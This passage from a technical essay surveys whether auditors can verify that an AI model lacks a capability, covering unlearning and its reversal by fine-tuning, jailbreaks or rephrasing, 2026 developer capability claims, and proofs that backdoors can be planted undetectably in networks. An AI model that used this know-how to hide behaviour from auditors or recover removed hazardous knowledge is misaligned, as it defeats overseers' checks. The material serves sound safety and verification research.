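Shilov and colleagues' own method, Selective Gradient Masking, is meant to have the same effect as filtering without requiring every document to be labelled correctly. The developer reserves the weights of a few units and one attention head in each block of the network, and articles labelled as biology change only those weights. After training, the developer sets them to zero. The resulting model relearned biology as slowly as the strictly filtered one, but took about 5% more computation to reach the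 same general performance.

Labelling is the main difficulty with filtering training data. Shilov and colleagues report that in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents was right about only 44% of the documents it flagged, which meant discarding over 8% of the data. They also cite that work as evidence that filtering withstands fine-tuning better than unlearning does. Their own experiments use small models and measure how well a model predicts text about biology, which only indirectly shows whether it could help someone do something dangerous.

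Newer results are mixed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even after fine-tuning on harmless data. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed with its method, JensUn++, did not return after retraining on material the model was supposed to keep. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that adding its technique to an existing method reduced the accuracy an attack recovered, among models that had forgotten equally well at the start.

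Fine-tuning on harmless data is a weak test of whether a capability is absent, because an adversary can choose the data. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, found that all the harmless data it tried reversed unlearning to some extent, and that data overlapping more with the forgotten material reversed more of it.

Some unlearning methods fail on one kind of data and succeed on another. *UNO* (2025) ran a short relearning attack on unlearned image generators and on controls retrained without the forgotten class. Every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the control when the data was handwritten digits, but recovered more than the control when it was photographs of faces.

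Slow relearning doesn't prove absence either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned them to stop using some of its rules, and then retrained them on the full grammar. The rules took longer to return after longer fine-tuning. Relearning the lowest-level rules took longer than learning them from random weights, because retraining first had to undo the suppression. T(M)/T(C) can therefore exceed 1 in a network that has been through the relevant training, and an auditor can't tell from a high ratio whether the knowledge is gone or strongly suppressed.

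Earlier studies had also recovered material that seemed to have been removed. Shilov and colleagues cite several from 2023 and 2024. Deeb and Roger, among others, recovered unlearned material by deliberate fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues by fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, Łucki and colleagues with jailbreaks, and Lynch and colleagues just by rephrasing the question.

### Unreadable but recoverable

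Dingeto found almost no trace of unlearned answers after RMU, while Shilov and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU recovered seven times faster than a control. The experiments used different networks and subjects, but the results are compatible. PIR reads the activations that the current weights produce, and RMU trains the network to make those activations uninformative. The weights can still contain most of what the network had learned, so a small change to them may be enough to make the activations informative again, as it is for the silent unit.

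| Test | Answer withheld | Knowledge unlearned with RMU | Knowledge never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| PIR | Usually finds the answer | Close to guessing | Close to guessing |
| Fine-tuning | One demonstration was enough in the audit game | About one seventh of the control's training | Sets the standard |

Dingeto calls unlearning "erasure" because no prompt, password or trigger brings the knowledge back, but doesn't claim that the model can't relearn it. This standard suits a model the public can use only through the developer's website, provided nobody steals the weights or gets access to fine-tuning. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so relearning time is the more relevant measure.

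*Deep Ignorance* found that an adversary could use the prompt to give a filtered model information it had never learned, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in their method. The elicitation budget therefore has to cover documents an adversary may supply, as well as prompts and training.

### How developers worded their claims in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI went from saying it could not show that its model Astra lacked a capability to saying that Astra had it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. The framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model at the level below, High, until safeguards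 sufficiently reduce the risks. At the Critical level, it requires such safeguards during development as well.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Without waiting for proof that Astra had these capabilities, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

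On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed Astra met it. The strongest evidence was two successful attacks that Astra had built by combining previously unknown flaws. One escaped a browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and the other gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. Astra's perfect score on a public benchmark was weaker evidence because it might have seen the material in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. The company no longer had to show that a capability was missing, but it still had to judge whether a few successful attacks implied success against "many" systems.

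The August statement also makes an absence claim by placing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High "rather than Critical". It doesn't describe how hard the evaluators tried to elicit Critical capabilities from that model, so readers can't tell what search budget the claim covers.

Developers can also support a claim that a capability is missing by comparing a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, notes in its summary of risk evaluations that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Such a comparison saves work and makes a dangerous new capability less likely, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one task, and any capability that testers failed to elicit from the older model could also be present in the new one. The method also doesn't work for a model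 that is stronger than all its predecessors. In September, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, so it could not rely on its assessment of a stronger predecessor.

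## What computational hardness rules out

For some absence claims, no efficient audit exists unless widely held beliefs in computer science or cryptography are wrong. An audit is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Better tests may eventually settle other claims that developers could not settle in 2026.

### Honest networks can be hard to check

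Deciding whether a ReLU network ever outputs a positive number is NP-hard, even when an honest developer gives the auditor all the weights. A fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle, called 3SAT, into a network. An example of the puzzle is

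(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d).

The task is to make each letter true or false so that all three clauses hold. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, build a network with one hidden layer from any such formula. Each letter becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the hidden units compute two kinds of quantity:

- For each letter, ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) gives the distance of a from ½. This is ½ if a is 0 or 1, and less for anything in between.
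- For each clause, a penalty is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For "a or b or c" the penalty is ReLU(1 − a − b − c), and "not a" enters as 1 − a.

The output is the sum of the distances, minus the sum of the penalties, plus a constant. With n letters, the constant is ½ − n/2, which makes the output ½ whenever every clause holds. In the example, setting b and c to true and a and d to false gives 2 − 0 − 3/2 = ½. If a and c are true and the others false, the second clause fails and the output is 2 − 1 − 3/2 = −½.

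Fractional inputs can't make the output positive if the puzzle has no solution. Moving an input away from 0 or 1 by some amount lowers the sum of the distances by that amount, and lowers the penalty of a failed clause by at most the same amount. So if every true-or-false choice fails some clause, the output never rises above −½. The network therefore has a positive output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. It needs only two hidden units per letter and one per clause, so the conversion is quick even for huge formulas.

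A solution to the puzzle proves that the feature is present, but there may be no short proof that a feature is absent. If every network that never outputs a positive number had a short proof of that fact, the class NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof. Most researchers doubt that the two classes are equal, so some of these networks probably have no short proof for any auditor to find.

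Checking a network can be hard even when the network is simple. Sälzer and Lange show that checking stays NP-hard when all weights and biases are limited to three values. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is also NP-hard, so even a rough estimate is hard for the auditor to compute. Networks that take a single number as input are also hard to check if they can have many layers.

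One general method lists the regions of input space on which the network is linear and checks each one. A hidden layer of 1,000 units can create about 500,000 regions with two inputs and about 3 × 10²³ with ten. Froese and colleagues prove that this enumeration is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming 3SAT takes exponential time.

These results mean that any fast method must fail on some networks, but trained networks may not be among them. Verification tools settled most of the tasks in the 2026 competition, including some on networks with millions of parameters. Checking is also fast if only a few ReLU inputs can change sign, because the auditor can try every combination of signs.

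An adversary who chooses the weights has good reason to avoid the easy cases. NP-hardness alone doesn't help the adversary much, because it doesn't provide a way to create a hard puzzle together with its solution. Cryptography provides a way to do this, under assumptions that researchers have tested for decades.

### Indistinguishable networks

Training uses random numbers, so an honest training procedure produces a distribution of networks, and a procedure that an adversary has altered produces another. Suppose an auditor receives one network and answers "honest" or "altered". The auditor's advantage is

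δ = |Pr("altered" for an altered network) − Pr("altered" for an honest network)|.

A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and a coin toss has 0. If half the networks are altered, an auditor with an advantage of at most δ is right with probability at most ½ + δ/2.

The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any inverse power of the problem size. They are statistically indistinguishable if even an auditor with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage. The largest advantage any auditor can achieve is called the total variation distance between the distributions.

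Suppose an honest trainer delivers the silent unit and an adversary delivers the firing unit, both with a random pattern s. The auditor's advantage is about 0.001 with a million black-box queries and 1 with white-box access.

If no efficient test can distinguish honest networks from altered ones with advantage greater than δ, then any efficient audit that certifies honest networks with probability at least 1 − γ also certifies altered ones with probability at least 1 − γ − δ. When the honest networks lack a feature and the altered ones have it, an efficient audit can't be both sound and complete. A sound audit would have to refuse nearly all the honest networks too.

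Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an adversary can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient auditor with black-box access can find an input on which the original and altered versions differ. The backdoor lets someone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by making a small change to any input.

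The result also covers white-box access for two simple types of model, networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and models that learn from fixed random functions of the input. No efficient auditor can tell altered models of these types from unaltered ones, even with all the weights and the training data.

Undetectable tampering with training is a serious obstacle to certifying that small changes to an input can't fool a classifier. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers with this robustness, but an adversary could alter the method undetectably. No efficient auditor could tell the altered classifiers from the originals, even though the adversary could fool the altered ones on every input with small changes.

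### When unlimited computation barely helps

The 2022 white-box result leaves open whether an auditor with enough computing power could spot the alteration. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, ruled this out for a class of deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers to produce m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Training leaves this matrix unchanged.
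- The remaining layers, taken together, stretch or shrink distances only by a bounded factor. Ordinary ReLU breaks this condition because it turns all negative numbers into 0, but a variant called leaky ReLU, which only shrinks them, can satisfy it.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

For such networks, the total variation distance between honest and altered models is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If n is 100 times m, the distance is 0.1, so an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power would guess correctly about 55% of the time. This distance isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an auditor who examined many networks from the same trainer might do better.

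The hidden property is a relation between inputs. Given any input, the trainer can produce a distant input that gives almost the same output. This could cause false matches in a system that compares images. The theorem doesn't show that a trainer could hide a detector for an arbitrary concept, such as a secret sticker, or a capability such as planning a cyberattack in this way.

Honest networks of this class also contain such pairs of inputs, so the claim that a network has none is false whether or not someone altered it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can find a pair efficiently, but an exhaustive search would eventually find one in either kind of network. The pair would prove that the property is present, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had put it there. The two trainers differ in whether they know a pair, and the weights contain almost no evidence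 about that.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the 2022 results did not examine whether someone without the key could fool the network just as well. For one of the two white-box types, an outsider with an efficient algorithm can do better than the person with the key. They describe work from 2024 that extended white-box undetectability to some language models. That work relied on stronger assumptions, and even the honest models had to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, so it is far from practical.

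### Recognising a trigger when someone uses it

An auditor who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it when it arrives as an input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about a known class of yes-or-no functions:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
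2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class, which must disagree with f on x* but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

The class is defendable if some strategy wins with high probability against every attacker. The defender has white-box access to the function.

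The twin units are easy to defend. Suppose the class contains the silent unit and the firing units for all patterns. The attacker's original unit almost certainly outputs 0 on a random x*, so f* must be the unit that fires on x*. The defender can therefore report a trigger whenever the unit fires on the given input. This rule is wrong only when a random input equals the original unit's pattern, which has a probability of about one in a billion.

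The attacker would do much better by choosing f after seeing x*. The original function could then be the unit that fires on x*, and the altered function a unit that fires on some other random string. Whichever function the defender received, it would almost always not fire on the given input, so the defender could only guess.

If computing power is unlimited, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of answers. The defender's lowest achievable chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to ½. If the VC dimension is 1,000, a reliable defence is possible only when the attacker changes far fewer than one answer in 1,000.

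The defence works by relearning the function. The defender records the received function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input. A sample this small contains no altered answers about 80% of the time. The defender repeats this with new samples and reports a trigger if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, this defence is efficient too. Some classes allow a much faster defence. A decision tree computes its output by running a series of tests on the input's digits. If an altered tree differs from the original on very few inputs, those inputs must go through many tests in at least one of the two trees. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can therefore flag any input that needs too many tests. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input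 needs 30 or more tests with probability below one in a million.

Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. This class allows obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it computes. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network. Training records might help, since a defender who knew a secret from the construction of the circuits used in the proof could easily detect the trigger.

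Knowing that a class of networks is defendable still doesn't let an auditor certify that a network in it lacks a feature. The defence flags inputs one at a time while the network is in use, and its guarantee covers only attackers whose method works for a randomly chosen trigger.

### Removing a behaviour without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that neutralise a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it. It compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The methods build on an idea from the 1980s for correcting programs that are wrong on a few inputs.

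Suppose a network should report whether a string of 30 digits contains an odd number of ones. It does so correctly except on s, where a firing unit reverses the answer. To classify a string x safely, the user can:

1. Draw a random string r.
2. Flip the digits of x wherever r has a one, and call the result x′.
3. Ask the network about r and x′.
4. Answer "odd" if exactly one of the two replies is "odd", and "even" otherwise.

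This gives the right answer whenever both replies are right. Each of the two strings is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that either equals s is at most 2 in 2³⁰, even if x is s. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or have evidence that one exists.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, where their method produces one corrected answer at a time. For another class of tasks, which includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs, it produces a whole clean model. In both cases, the result is essentially the same whether or not the original network had a backdoor.

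Randomised smoothing keeps its noisy copies near the original input, so an adversary can defeat it by corrupting the network's answers throughout that neighbourhood. The newer methods spread their queries over the whole distribution, where a network that is accurate on average must usually be right.

These methods need only black-box access and assume nothing about the network that the user can't check. But they rely on the structure of the correct answers, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real models. The firing unit also remains in the network and still responds to s, so the user can claim only that the corrected system no longer depends on it.

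### Controlling the randomness and the data

In the white-box results from 2022 and 2026, altered training differs from honest training only in how the trainer generates random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore suggest taking control of those numbers away from the trainer. The auditor could supply them, or the trainer could prove that it drew them correctly. Several parties could also generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one party is honest.

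The auditor also needs evidence that the trainer used these numbers and followed the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Cryptographic proofs of computation can provide this evidence, but producing one takes considerably more computation than the training. The approach suits a customer who specifies the algorithm and data and only rents computing power. If the developer chooses the algorithm and data, a valid proof shows only that the developer followed its own procedure, which may itself create the hidden behaviour.

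Changing the network after delivery is a less reliable way to disrupt a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that their black-box backdoors can survive a few more steps of training. They leave open to what extent the white-box ones can.

### Short advice instead of a proof

Some true absence claims probably have no short proof but might still have a short explanation that a computer could check. Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) turns this hope into a conjecture. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

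The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never map two inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n binary digits of input and 3n of output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

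- For every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved randomly. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also does. The probability that none of them does is roughly

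(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, this probability is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with the property presumably has some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and the advice could include this fact.

Many absence claims can take this form. Let K be a circuit that reads n digits and outputs 0 or 1. We can build a reversible circuit that reads three n-digit strings, x, y and z. It returns them unchanged if K(x) = 1 and flips every digit of z if K(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when K(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P if and only if K never outputs 1. With n = 30, K could be a circuit version of either twin.

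If the conjecture is true, V accepts the circuit for the silent twin when given suitable advice. But it might also accept the circuit for the firing twin, because the conjecture limits wrong acceptances only among random circuits, and an adversary doesn't choose circuits at random. Neyman concedes that V will make some mistakes of this kind. For example, some circuits leave the first n digits alone and scramble the rest without any visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate, about 37% of them have property P by chance. V has to accept all of those, and it may be unable to reject the others.

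This tolerance for error makes the conjecture plausible. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) uses a slightly weaker version, which counts only random circuits that lack property P. If V had to reject all such circuits instead of 99% of them, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP. The same post shows that, under an extra assumption, the weaker version implies much stronger ones.

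The conjecture is unproven. Neyman suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. Hilton has said that the Alignment Research Center would have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out not to be rare among random circuits. Researchers have since proposed another setting for it, random neural networks whose activation functions have an average output of 0 for Gaussian inputs. Such networks give nearly independent outputs on different inputs, so a surprising absence would again call for an explanation.

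The center has focused on the matching sampling principle since 2025, as its posts *Competing with sampling* and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describe.
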